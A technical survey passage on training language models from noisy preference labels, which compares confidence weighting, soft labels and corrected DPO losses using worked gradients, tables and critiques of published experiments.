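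Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this danger in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, using a method that trains only on low-loss examples. They built an artificial dataset of concentric circles in which labels towards the top were more likely to be wrong. After ten rounds of training, the method was selecting most of its examples from the clean region at the bottom. Weighting examples by confidence shifts the training data in the same direction, though less sharply than outright selection.

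With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to treat every input separately, the shift would not change which of two responses ranks higher, because any positive weight that depends only on the input leaves the more likely label more likely. The strength of the preference can still be wrong. Menon and colleagues showed that a cut-off t on the true probability becomes t + f(x)·(1 − 2t) on the noisy one, where f(x) is the flip rate. The two cut-offs are equal for every example only if t is one half. Noise can also reverse the order of two examples. An example with a true probability of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.4 has a noisy probability of 0.58, which puts it below an example with a true probability of 0.7 and no flips.

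Symmetric losses have a weaker guarantee here too. Ghosh and colleagues proved that varying flip rates do no harm if all of them are below one half and some classifier has zero loss on clean labels. If no classifier does, the clean loss can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − 2f), where f is the highest flip rate. If f is 0.4, a clean loss of 0.05 could become 0.25.

Loss correction can also handle noise that varies between examples, but *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) notes that this depends on knowing each example's transition matrix. Berthon and colleagues proposed using confidence scores to get these matrices. They define the score as the probability that the recorded label is right, given the example and the label, which is the p in a confidence weight. They then convert the scores into flip rates and use each example's rates to apply forward correction to it.

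The conversion is necessary because the flip rate is the chance of a wrong label given which response is truly safer, while 1 − p is the chance of a wrong label given what the annotator recorded. Suppose an annotator errs on 10% of comparisons, and in one kind of comparison the shorter response is safer 95% of the time. The label is right with probability 0.99 when the annotator marks the shorter response as safer, but only 0.32 when the annotator marks the longer one. The flip rate is 0.1 in both cases. Using 1 − p as the flip rate is correct only if both orders were equally likely before the annotator labeled the pair.

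Berthon and colleagues therefore estimate two more quantities during training: how likely each label is to appear in the noisy data, and how likely it is to be correct. They take the second from the classifier they are training, so its early mistakes can carry over into the correction. They also assume that confidence scores from networks trained with cross-entropy are approximately calibrated, but the previous section showed that scores from probes trained that way often aren't.

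### Three treatments of one preference pair

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, treats loss correction, reweighting and softened labels as separate families of methods. A single preference pair shows how they differ. Let m be the DPO margin of the response recorded as better, and let p be the probability that the recorded order is correct. The loss is L(+) = −log sigmoid(m) for the recorded order and L(−) = −log sigmoid(−m) for the reverse. Their gradients with respect to m are −sigmoid(−m) and sigmoid(m). Training raises the margin when the gradient is negative.

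The confidence weight 2p − 1 multiplies the first gradient:

−(2p − 1)·sigmoid(−m)

The soft label mixes both gradients in proportion to their probabilities:

−p·sigmoid(−m) + (1 − p)·sigmoid(m) = sigmoid(m) − p

The unbiased correction with flip rate e subtracts the reverse order instead of adding it:

[−(1 − e)·sigmoid(−m) − e·sigmoid(m)] / (1 − 2e) = −sigmoid(−m) − e/(1 − 2e)

For p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the gradients are:

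| Treatment | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | −0.500 | −0.119 | −0.047 |
| Confidence weight | −0.400 | −0.095 | −0.038 |
| Soft label | −0.400 | −0.019 | +0.053 |
| Unbiased correction | −0.625 | −0.244 | −0.172 |

The confidence weight and the soft label give the same gradient at the start of training, but by a margin of 2, the confidence weight's gradient is five times as large. The soft label's gradient reaches zero when sigmoid(m) = p, which here happens at a margin of 2.2. The confidence weight's gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, as in ordinary DPO. The corrected gradient never gets weaker than −0.125, however large the margin.

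All of this follows from the identity L(−) = L(+) + m. The soft-label loss becomes L(+) + (1 − p)·m, which adds a constant pull towards smaller margins, while the corrected loss becomes L(+) − m·e/(1 − 2e), which adds a constant push towards larger ones. Chowdhury and colleagues derived the same constants for DPO. Since L(+) approaches zero as the margin m grows, the corrected loss on a single pair has no lower bound. Nothing else in the DPO loss would limit the margin's growth, because the reference model enters only through the margin.

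The soft label has the most direct justification for a single pair. If the recorded label is right with probability p, the gradient on the true label is −sigmoid(−m) with probability p and sigmoid(m) otherwise, where m is the margin. The average is the soft-label gradient. The same reasoning gives a weight of 2p − 1 if reversing the label changes only the gradient's sign and not its size. DPO meets that condition only at a margin of zero, but a symmetric loss meets it at every margin, which makes the soft label and the 2p − 1 weight the same method for that loss.

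The soft label doesn't distinguish doubt about the label from a case where the two responses are nearly equally good. If one response is plainly dangerous but the annotator is careless, the policy should learn a strong preference, but training on the soft label gives it a moderate one.

The unbiased correction looks too aggressive on a single pair because it is only justified on average over many labels. Suppose ten annotators compare the same two responses and one gets the order wrong. Nine labels each add a constant push of 0.125 towards the better response and the tenth adds the same push the other way, for a net push of 1. This exactly offsets the wrong label's effect, so the total gradient is the same as ten correct labels would give. But preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so the errors have to cancel across different pairs that have something in common. A large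 policy can memorize individual pairs, including mislabeled ones, and then nothing offsets the constant push on those pairs.

Forward correction avoids this. Its loss for the pair is

−log[(1 − e)·sigmoid(m) + e·sigmoid(−m)]

which can't fall below −log(1 − e). Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss and rejected it as biased. Its average does differ from the clean loss, but by the theorem of Patrini and colleagues the best policy is unchanged if the flip rate is right. At e = 0.1 its gradients at margins of 0, 2 and 3 are −0.400, −0.104 and −0.042, close to those of the confidence weight. The two separate when the policy disagrees with the label. At a margin of −3, forward correction gives −0.26 and the confidence weight −0.76, because with forward correction a strong disagreement counts as evidence that the label is wrong. This helps if other pairs have taught the policy the right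 answer, and slows learning if they have taught it the wrong one.

### What a wrong probability does

Suppose now that the true flip rate is e but the developer assumes a rate of a. A correct label is then recorded with probability 1 − e and a reversed one with probability e. Averaging the corrected loss over both gives

[(1 − e − a)·L(+) + (e − a)·L(−)] / (1 − 2a)

where the plus sign now marks the truly better order. If a equals e, the second term vanishes and only the clean loss remains.

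When the flip rate is uncertain, guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. Suppose the true rate is 0.2. If the developer assumes 0.1, the average loss is 0.875·L(+) + 0.125·L(−), which is equivalent to a soft label of 0.875. The margin then settles at 1.9, compared with 1.4 without correction, so even a partial correction helps. If the developer assumes 0.3, the average loss is 1.25·L(+) − 0.25·L(−), which has no minimum. It keeps falling as the margin grows, however many labels are averaged.

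A wrong assumed flip rate does less damage when people's preferences are divided. If people prefer a response 70% of the time and the true flip rate is 0.2, the policy learns a preference of 65% with an assumed rate of 0.1, and 80% with an assumed rate of 0.3. If people prefer the response 90% of the time, an assumed rate of 0.3 would require a preference of 110%, so the margin grows without limit.

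Natarajan and colleagues tested their methods on six small datasets with assumed flip rates that were off by 0.1 to 0.4. Accuracy mostly stayed close to its level with the correct rates, and they concluded that their methods are fairly robust. But accuracy depends only on which label the classifier picks. When both labels have the same flip rate, a wrong assumed rate below one half changes the best classifier's confidence but not the label it picks. The test therefore can't detect the inflated margins that would matter in DPO.

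An overconfident probe does similar damage through confidence weights. If a pair's label is right 60% of the time but the probe scores it 0.95, its weight is 0.9 instead of 0.2. A hundred such pairs contain about 40 wrong labels, each pushing the policy 4.5 times as hard as it would with a calibrated score. With soft labels, the same error raises the margin at which training stops from 0.4 to 2.9.

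The effect of a miscalibrated probe depends on the pattern of its errors. If every weight is wrong by the same factor, changing the learning rate can undo the error. Adam, a common optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, would cancel most of it anyway. Soft labels and corrected losses lack this protection because their probabilities also determine the margin that training converges to.

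An error that changes the *ratio* between weights changes which pairs the policy learns most from. For example, a probe whose logits are twice as large as they should be would give the wireless pair less than five times the weight of the borderline pair, instead of seven times. The policy then trains more on doubtful pairs and learns less efficiently. If the weights depend only on the two responses and not on which one the annotator chose, more data can make up for much of this inefficiency, because right labels still outnumber wrong ones among similar pairs.

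More data doesn't help if the probe and the annotators make the same mistakes on the same kind of example. Suppose annotators label 60% of pairs about medication doses correctly, and the probe has learned their misconception. It gives the correct labels an average weight of 0.3 and the wrong ones 0.9. For every 100 pairs, the correct labels then have a total weight of 18 and the wrong ones 36. If the pairs are similar enough for the policy to treat them alike, it ends up preferring the worse response two to one, and collecting ten times as many pairs would only bring it closer to that preference. Unweighted DPO would have learned the correct order, because most of the labels were right.

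## Does weighting preference pairs by confidence improve training?

In the most direct test so far, weighting preference pairs by confidence raised the trained policy's scores by about three percentage points on average, but the confidence came from a separate small language model, not a probe. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić ran the test in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO), uses the weight 2p − 1 from the previous section.

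### A small model that labels and weights

The researchers start with human-labelled preference pairs and set aside the labels on 70% of them. On the other 30%, they train a small annotator model, either OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B, after replacing its output layer with one that gives a single score. They use the Bradley-Terry loss, so the annotator learns to score preferred responses higher. It then scores both responses in every remaining pair. The response with the higher score, s⁺, becomes the preferred one, and the pair gets the weight

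w = 2·(sigmoid(s⁺ − s⁻) − 0.5)

The sigmoid of the score difference is the annotator's probability p that its label is right, and the pair's weight w is 2p − 1. The annotator always picks the response with the higher score, so p is at least 0.5 and w lies between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. A larger policy, with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, then trains on the annotator's labels, and w multiplies each pair's loss.

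The main measure is gold reward accuracy, the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model scores the policy's response above the response from the same policy before preference training. If training brought no improvement, this share would be about 50%.

Before they tried weights, the researchers simply dropped the less confident pairs. The table shows gold reward accuracy averaged over the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, the helpfulness half, and both together:

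| Training pairs | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| All, annotator's labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| All, human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |

Training on fewer preference pairs gave better policies when the annotator was confident about those pairs. However, confidence tracks both how likely the label is to be right and how different the two responses are, so either could explain the improvement. Training on human labels for the same confident pairs would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

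Confidence weighting (CW-PO) drops no pairs. The researchers tested it with three preference losses (DPO, its variant IPO, and the corrected DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues) on two policies and three datasets: HH-RLHF, a set of Reddit post summaries, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses. CW-PO had the best score in 15 of the 18 combinations. It averaged 69.1%, compared with 65.8% for human labels and 65.7% for an earlier method by Tao and Li that trains on a small model's labels without weights. The reported gains of 5% and 5.2% are relative. With GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 70.6%, 66.3% and 66.0%, so the result doesn't depend on one reward model.

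The gains may shrink for larger policies. On HH-RLHF with DPO, CW-PO beat the unweighted method by 7.5 points on a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters, 10 points at 3 billion and 3.2 points at 7 billion, but did worse by 0.8 points at 14 billion.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

The comparison with Tao and Li's method doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the two methods train their annotators differently. CW-PO's annotators agreed with human labels 65% of the time on average, while annotators trained Tao and Li's way agreed 55% of the time, so better labels could explain part of the gain.

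The selection experiment offers a fairer baseline, since its unweighted policies trained on labels from the same kind of annotator that CW-PO uses. CW-PO averaged 71.8% with OPT-1.3B and 72.7% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 66.7% and 60.8% for the unweighted policies. But the CW-PO and unweighted figures seem to come from different sets of runs. For OPT-1.3B trained on human labels from HH-RLHF, the paper reports 64.4% in the selection experiment and 71.5% in its comparison of model sizes, and CW-PO's 69.9% falls between them. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on human labels, it reports 61.8% and 71.1%. The descriptions of the set-ups don't explain these gaps, which are larger than most of CW-PO's gains.

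A comparison of four weights, all on Qwen2.5-7B, raises the same doubt. Here d is the difference between the two scores:

| Weight | Average accuracy | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2p − 1 | 72.7% | Runs from 0 for a tie to 1 |
| Smaller of 0.2·d and 1 | 70.1% | Reaches 1 only when p is above 0.99 |
| p | 69.4% | Never falls below 0.5 |
| Smaller of d and 1 | 68.4% | Reaches 1 when p is 0.73 |

Weighting by p can make one pair count at most twice as much as another, so it is surprising that the policy trained this way scored 8.6 points above the unweighted policy in the selection experiment. The differences within the table are better evidence, and they favour 2p − 1.

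The claim that CW-PO beats human labels also rests on comparing policies with different starting points. Before preference training, each policy goes through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which differ depending on whether humans or the annotator labelled the pairs. Gold reward accuracy measures only how much each policy improves on its own starting point, so a policy that starts worse can score higher because it has more room to improve.

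The researchers trained each policy once because of the cost. They report standard deviations, mostly between one and five points, but calculated them by splitting the test set into three parts. These deviations therefore don't measure how much the result would change if the same training were repeated.

Afzali and colleagues also call the weight "well-calibrated", but they show only that it lies between 0 and 1, which is true for any p from 0.5 to 1, whether or not p is accurate. If the annotator were calibrated, about 95% of its labels with a weight of 0.9 would be right, but the paper doesn't check this. A calibrated annotator that is right 65% of the time would also have an average weight of 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30.

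In one example, a user wants to get away with not paying taxes, and the annotator's label has a weight of 0.9999. That implies a 1 in 20,000 chance of error, but the human annotator chose the other response. Neither response addresses the question. The researchers picked this example to illustrate confident disagreement, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

### How many pairs still count

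Unequal weights make a dataset act like a smaller one. The average of n equally noisy measurements has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one measurement. A weighted average has a variance of σ²·Σw²/(Σw)². The number of equally weighted measurements that would give the same variance is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose 900 pairs have a weight of 0.1 and 100 pairs have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 190 and their squares to 109, so n_eff = 190²/109, or about 331. The policy's updates are about as noisy as if it had trained on 331 equally weighted pairs instead of 1,000.

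The loss can be worthwhile if the weights are right. Suppose labels are right 55% of the time in the large group and always right in the small one, which is what weights of 0.1 and 1 imply under the 2p − 1 rule. Let each right label push the policy one unit in the right direction and each wrong label push it one unit back, and take the random variation in each push to have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the net push to the noise is then:

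| Training | Small group always right | Small group right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs weighted equally | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Weights of 0.1 and 1 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| Small group only | 10.0 | 2.0 |

When the confidence scores are correct, weighting nearly doubles the ratio. The 100 confident pairs alone bring it to 10.0, and adding the other 900 raises it only to 10.4. CW-PO's results with OPT-1.3B fit this pattern on harmlessness, where the weighted policy scored 72.9% and the policy trained on only the most confident 30% of pairs scored 72.3%.

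If the annotator is overconfident and only 60% of the labels in the small group are correct, weighting the pairs by confidence does worse than leaving them unweighted. The effective sample size is 331 whether or not the annotator is overconfident, because it depends only on the weights.

A large effective sample size isn't a good sign in itself, either. If an annotator's score differences are all far too large, every weight in CW-PO moves towards 1. The effective sample size then approaches the full number of pairs, and the policy trains almost as if there were no weights.

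### Weights lose their effect over long training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights on training examples can lose their effect on a large network as training continues. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks favoured the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images they labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. The same happened when 5% of the training labels were wrong, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

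At a large margin m, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to m is about w·e^(−m) in size for a pair with weight w. If nothing else affects the pair, its margin grows roughly as log(w·t), where t is the number of training steps. A pair with a weight of 0.1 therefore needs about ten times as many steps as a full-weight pair to reach a given margin, so if its label is wrong, the policy still learns it, but later. After the same number of steps, its margin is lower by log 10, or about 2.3, which is a big difference when margins are around 2 and a minor one when they are around 50.

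Later theory supports this account, but only under certain conditions. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that when a linear classifier can fit every training label, weights change how fast it reaches its final decision boundary but not where that boundary lies. When the classifier can't fit every label, the weights still affect the result. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributed the weights' fading effect to losses that shrink exponentially, such as the logistic loss in DPO. A loss that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/m, preserves the weights' effect, and in the paper's experiments it raised test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

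Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) largely replicated these results, although L2 helped only when the training classes were balanced.

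Preference training usually stops long before the effect of weights fades this far. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases. Developers normally train it for three or four passes, but the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. CW-PO's policies trained for five passes. A developer who trains for longer can't rely on small weights to keep wrong labels from affecting the policy. Removing pairs is more dependable, since a pair with a weight of zero never changes the policy. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, while weighting them did not.

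### What doubtful pairs can still teach

Giving a hard pair a low weight discards information if its label is correct. Xu and colleagues suggest giving larger weights to examples near the decision boundary, because these determine where the boundary lies. This is the opposite of confidence weighting, and it assumes that the labels are correct.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that close preference pairs hurt under DPO but help under a different loss. Closeness was the gap between the ratings that language models had given the two responses in UltraFeedback. DPO worked best on 5,000 pairs with large gaps and got worse as the gaps narrowed. One likely reason is that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are nearly alike.

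MixDPO trains on preference pairs in order from the largest gap to the smallest. It uses DPO until the gap falls below a threshold, then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response alone. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' preference for long answers.

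| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5, 10% of pairs swapped | 8.7% | 30.3% |

Part of the gain comes from the ordering. When the researchers kept the ordering but dropped the close pairs, the length-controlled win rate was lower, so the close pairs also contributed. But the benefit depends heavily on the threshold, and the gain in the length-controlled rate vanished when the researchers swapped the closest 10% of pairs with the next closest 10%. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, MixDPO did worse than DPO, winning 16.6% of comparisons to DPO's 20.4%.

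A rating gap differs from a probe's confidence. A small rating gap means the responses are about equally good, but a probe can also be unsure about a pair in which one response is clearly worse. If such pairs get low weights, they are neglected in training, like the dosing questions in the previous section.

For safety data, MixDPO's use of supervised fine-tuning on close pairs would work only on some of them. If both responses are safe, their order hardly matters and either is a reasonable target, but if both are harmful, training on the "preferred" one teaches the model to give harmful responses. A harmfulness probe can give a gap near zero in both cases, so a developer who wants to reuse close pairs needs each response's score as well as the gap.

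### From an annotator to a probe

CW-PO's annotator is built much like a probe, since its last layer is a linear function of a language model's activations. The main difference in construction is that the researchers trained the whole small model, not just the last layer. The 2p − 1 rule works for any source of confidence, and the finding that confident pairs make better training data may well hold for probes too.

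The annotator in CW-PO weights labels it has chosen itself, so it never assigns them a probability below 0.5. A probe in safety fine-tuning would usually score labels from people or another model, and it may assign some of them a probability below 0.5. The 2p − 1 rule then gives those labels a negative weight, which would train the policy towards the opposite label. Setting negative weights to zero avoids this, but CW-PO provides no evidence on how well it works. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead adjusts only the pairs whose labels the trained model contradicts.

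CW-PO's weights are also fixed before the policy starts training and come from a separate annotator model, so training the policy can't change them. A probe on a frozen copy of the policy would give equally stable weights, but that copy is more likely than a separate annotator to share the policy's mistakes.

Fixed weights don't help with new responses. When the annotator labeled responses that a Qwen policy generated during training, gold reward accuracy on HH-RLHF was 55.1% with weights and 56.3% without. A dedicated reward model about the annotator's size reached 85.3%. Afzali and colleagues attribute the annotator's lower accuracy to the difference between the policy's new responses and the annotator's training data, though the reward model was also trained differently.

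Studies that weight safety data have so far taken their weights from sources other than probes. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* uses a guardrail model that scores a response a few words at a time, estimating the probability that it is safe so far. The method weights the ordinary training loss for those words by this probability, and a KL penalty by one minus the probability. If the guardrail gives a passage a 0.2 probability of being safe, the policy learns little from it and mostly stays close to the original, safety-trained model. The method beat the best alternative by about 20%.

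The same study shows that confident mistakes can make a fine-tuned model much less safe. The researchers filtered a set of harmful examples with a guardrail and fine-tuned a small Llama model on whatever passed. When the guardrail missed 3% of the harmful examples, the model scored 79% on a safety test. With another guardrail that missed 18%, it scored 56%. Adding a misleading ending to the harmful responses raised the first guardrail's misses to 34%, and the safety score fell to 15%. Scoring the response in stages helps because the guardrail rates the harmful part as unsafe before it reaches the ending.

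*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) learns its weights by comparing whole distributions of examples, then trains on the examples with the largest weights. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using a probe on the policy. It uses the safety knowledge of the model being fine-tuned to reduce the weight of harmful examples in each batch. If fine-tuning erodes that knowledge, the weights could become less reliable just as the model becomes less safe. To reduce this risk, the researchers first train the model so that harmful examples have little effect on it at the start of fine-tuning.

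## Can corrected preference losses make up for wrong labels?

Corrected losses can offset much of the damage from wrong labels when the errors are random. In one set of experiments, policies trained with corrected losses on preference pairs with 30% of the labels reversed beat policies trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. Corrected losses help much less when the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn, as a probe's errors probably do, unless the developer knows what the pattern depends on.

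### One flip rate for every pair

The simplest corrections assume that every label has the same chance e of being reversed. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, gives every pair the same soft label:

conservative loss = (1 − e)·L(+) + e·L(−)

Here L(+) is the DPO loss for the recorded order and L(−) is the loss for the reverse order. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, offers this loss through a setting called label smoothing. Robust DPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues, is the unbiased correction described earlier:

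robust loss = [(1 − e)·L(+) − e·L(−)] / (1 − 2e)

The minus sign is essential because a plus sign would make this a constant multiple of the conservative loss, which weakens the learned preference instead of restoring it.

In the earlier example, a flip rate of 20% cut response A's share of wins from 95% to 77% and ordinary DPO's margin from 2.9 to 1.2. Conservative DPO shrinks the preference again, to a target of 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.23, or about 66%, and a margin of 0.7. Robust DPO restores the margin to 2.9 if the data are plentiful and the assumed flip rate is right.

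Chowdhury and colleagues tested both losses by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the preference labels reversed. After 1,000 steps, reviews from the model trained with robust DPO averaged 0.99 on a sentiment classifier, the same as with ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The task suits robust DPO because the researchers had removed pairs of reviews with nearly equal scores.

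They treat the flip rate as known and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice, which requires some clean labels or another measure of quality. If the held-out labels contain the same flips, the ordinary loss on them will be lower for a policy that predicts the flipped labels, so cross-validation will favour no correction.

Neither loss can identify a wrong label. Conservative DPO discounts every pair equally, and robust DPO strengthens the update from every pair, including those with reversed labels.

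### A flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate depend on the pair. Write s = sigmoid(m) for the policy's probability of the recorded order and e(x) for the pair's flip rate. The loss in their method, FA-DPO, is

−log[(1 − e(x))·s + e(x)·(1 − s)]

This is forward correction with a separate rate for each pair. It multiplies the ordinary DPO gradient by

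(1 − 2e(x))·s / [(1 − 2e(x))·s + e(x)]

At a margin of zero, the factor is 1 − 2e(x). A pair with a flip rate of 0.1 keeps 80% of its gradient, and a pair with a flip rate of 0.5 has no effect. At 0.8 the factor is −0.6, so the pair trains the policy towards the opposite order. FA-DPO can therefore reverse an individual label, which neither of the single-rate methods can do.

FA-DPO computes e(x) by logistic regression from the lengths of the two responses, the probabilities the policy gives them, and their implicit rewards, β·log(π/π_ref). For each of these, it uses the average over the two responses and the size of the difference. A warm-up first fits this flip model, and training then alternates between the flip model and the policy. With 20% of labels flipped in one dataset, the warm-up raised the win rate against the starting model from 57% to 70% under one training schedule and from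 53% to 83% under another.

The theory behind FA-DPO is partly circular. If the flip rates are right, the policy converges to the one that clean labels would give. But the flip rates converge to the right values if the policy already predicts people's true preferences, and in practice neither the rates nor the policy is right at the start.

FA-DPO could use a probe's score as another feature. If the only feature were the size of the gap between the two responses' probe logits, the flip model would be sigmoid(a·gap + c), the same form as Platt scaling. The developer wouldn't need a calibrated probe, because training would fit a and c to the recorded labels. But the fit would also depend on the policy's current predictions, so if those are wrong, a and c will be wrong too.

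The sign of the gap, which shows whether the probe agrees with the recorded label, is harder to use. All of FA-DPO's features stay the same when the two responses swap places. If e(x) depended on which response the annotator chose, the modelled probabilities of the two possible labels would no longer add up to one. To use the sign, a developer has to estimate two flip rates per pair, one for each true order, which a probe score alone doesn't provide.

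Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on label flips that followed a pattern. They built a random logistic model of the features, tuned it to select a set share of the pairs, and reversed every label it selected. FA-DPO's own flip model could use only the length features, so it couldn't match the pattern exactly. The table shows results for the language model Pythia-1B with 40% of labels reversed. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs in which the policy's margin favours the better response, and the win rate is measured against the model before preference training.

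| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| Conservative DPO | 53.9% | 67.1% | 60.9% | 49.1% |
| Robust DPO | 47.7% | 57.8% | 56.8% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 70.8% | 69.8% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

A single error rate of 0.4 describes this data badly, because nearly all the labels are wrong for some kinds of pairs and nearly all are right for the others. FA-DPO can learn to reverse the labels in the first group if it has features that separate the two groups. Here, the flips came from the same type of model that FA-DPO fits, using some of the same features.

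### Using the policy's own margins

A developer may not know which features predict errors. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO instead look for labels that conflict with the policy's preferences. If a policy has learned from thousands of pairs and still strongly favours the response labelled worse, that label may be wrong.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, divide each pair's loss among three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is effectively a tie. They first standardize the margin by subtracting the running mean and dividing by the running standard deviation. Call the result z. In the version used for most of their results, the three possibilities get these scores, plus constants:

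- right: z / 0.55
- reversed: −z / 0.55
- tie: −|z| / 1.15

PLC-DPO applies a softmax to the scores to get shares that add up to one. It uses these shares to weight L(+), L(−) and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. It then mixes the result with the ordinary DPO loss, giving the corrected loss more weight when one share dominates.

For example, if a pair has z = −1 and the constants are equal, the shares are 2% right, 91% reversed and 6% tie. At full correction strength, PLC-DPO mostly reverses this pair, with about 70% of its final loss going to the reverse order and 26% to the recorded one.

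Because PLC-DPO subtracts the mean margin, it picks out labels to which the policy gives a lower probability than usual, even if that probability is above 50%. For example, if the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has z = −1. The policy gives that pair's label a probability of 73%, but PLC-DPO still trains mostly on the reverse order.

An ablation by Cho and colleagues compares discounting doubtful pairs with reversing them. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with parts of the method removed and averaged its win rate against ordinary DPO over four benchmarks:

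| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 59.0% |
| No tie loss | 57.6% |
| No standardization | 57.5% |
| Lower weights for doubtful pairs, no reversal or tie loss | 53.4% |
| No reversal | 51.6% |
| No warm-up or confidence gate | 48.9% |

Confidence weighting alone gave less than half of the full method's gain. Each result comes from a single run, and one of the four benchmarks has only 80 prompts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

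*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* takes a more selective approach, RW-DPO. Each pair gets a reliability R between 0 and 1, and the modelled probability of its recorded label is

R·s + (1 − R)·(1 − s)

When R = 1, this is ordinary DPO. When R = 0.5, the pair has no effect, and when R = 0, the label is reversed. The formula is the same as FA-DPO's with e(x) = 1 − R, but RW-DPO estimates each R separately instead of computing it from features. A single label isn't enough to determine R, so RW-DPO adds a penalty on −log R. The penalty keeps R at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label by more than a chosen cut-off. It stops growing once R is small enough, so R can fall to 0 under some settings.

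The researchers ruled out full reversal in their language-model experiments. With their settings, R is about 0.90 for a pair whose margin is one standard deviation below zero and about 0.64 at two standard deviations below, and it can't fall below 0.54. A pair has no effect at R = 0.5, so a contradicted pair keeps at most 28% of its usual gradient when R is 0.64 and at most 8% when R is 0.54. This nearly discards the pairs that the policy contradicts most strongly.

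Margin-based methods also need most labels to be right. Reversing every label and replacing every R with 1 − R would leave the modelled probabilities unchanged. RW-DPO starts from a policy trained by ordinary DPO, and its penalty favours solutions that count most labels as correct. If that first policy has learned the wrong preferences, the method may treat correct labels as wrong.

| Method | Source of the flip rate | What it needs | Can it reverse one pair? |
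|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | One rate for all pairs | The flip rate | No, it discounts all pairs alike |
| Robust DPO | One rate for all pairs | The flip rate | No, it corrects only on average |
| FA-DPO | Features of the pair | Features that predict errors, and a reasonable policy | Yes, if the rate exceeds 0.5 |
| PLC-DPO | Standardized margin | A policy that is right about most pairs | Yes, in part |
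| RW-DPO | Rescaled margin, with a penalty | A policy that is right about most pairs | Yes, under some settings |

### Why the margins need rescaling

A policy's margins usually grow in magnitude during training, so a fixed cut-off catches more pairs over time. Suppose a method discounts every pair with a margin below −1. A pair with a margin of −0.6 early in training keeps its full weight. If all the margins later double, that pair reaches −1.2 and loses weight, although its position relative to the other pairs hasn't changed. Discounting pairs whose labels the policy contradicts also weakens the training signal that limits the margins, so they grow further and the method discounts still more pairs.

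RW-DPO therefore divides each margin by a robust estimate of the standard deviation, based on the 2,000 most recent margins. It doesn't subtract the mean, so a negative value still means that the policy contradicts the label. PLC-DPO also rescales the margins, but it moves the zero point too.

The policy's probabilities, which the correction relies on, can lose calibration during training. If a margin doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, the corresponding probability rises from 0.65 to 0.77, which is too extreme if the policy hasn't become more accurate. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO divide the margins by their standard deviation, which works like temperature scaling with a temperature that changes during training. But ordinary temperature scaling chooses the temperature by comparing scores with labels, while these methods use only the spread of the margins. If the policy has become more accurate, its disagreement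 with a label should count for more, and rescaling removes that information.

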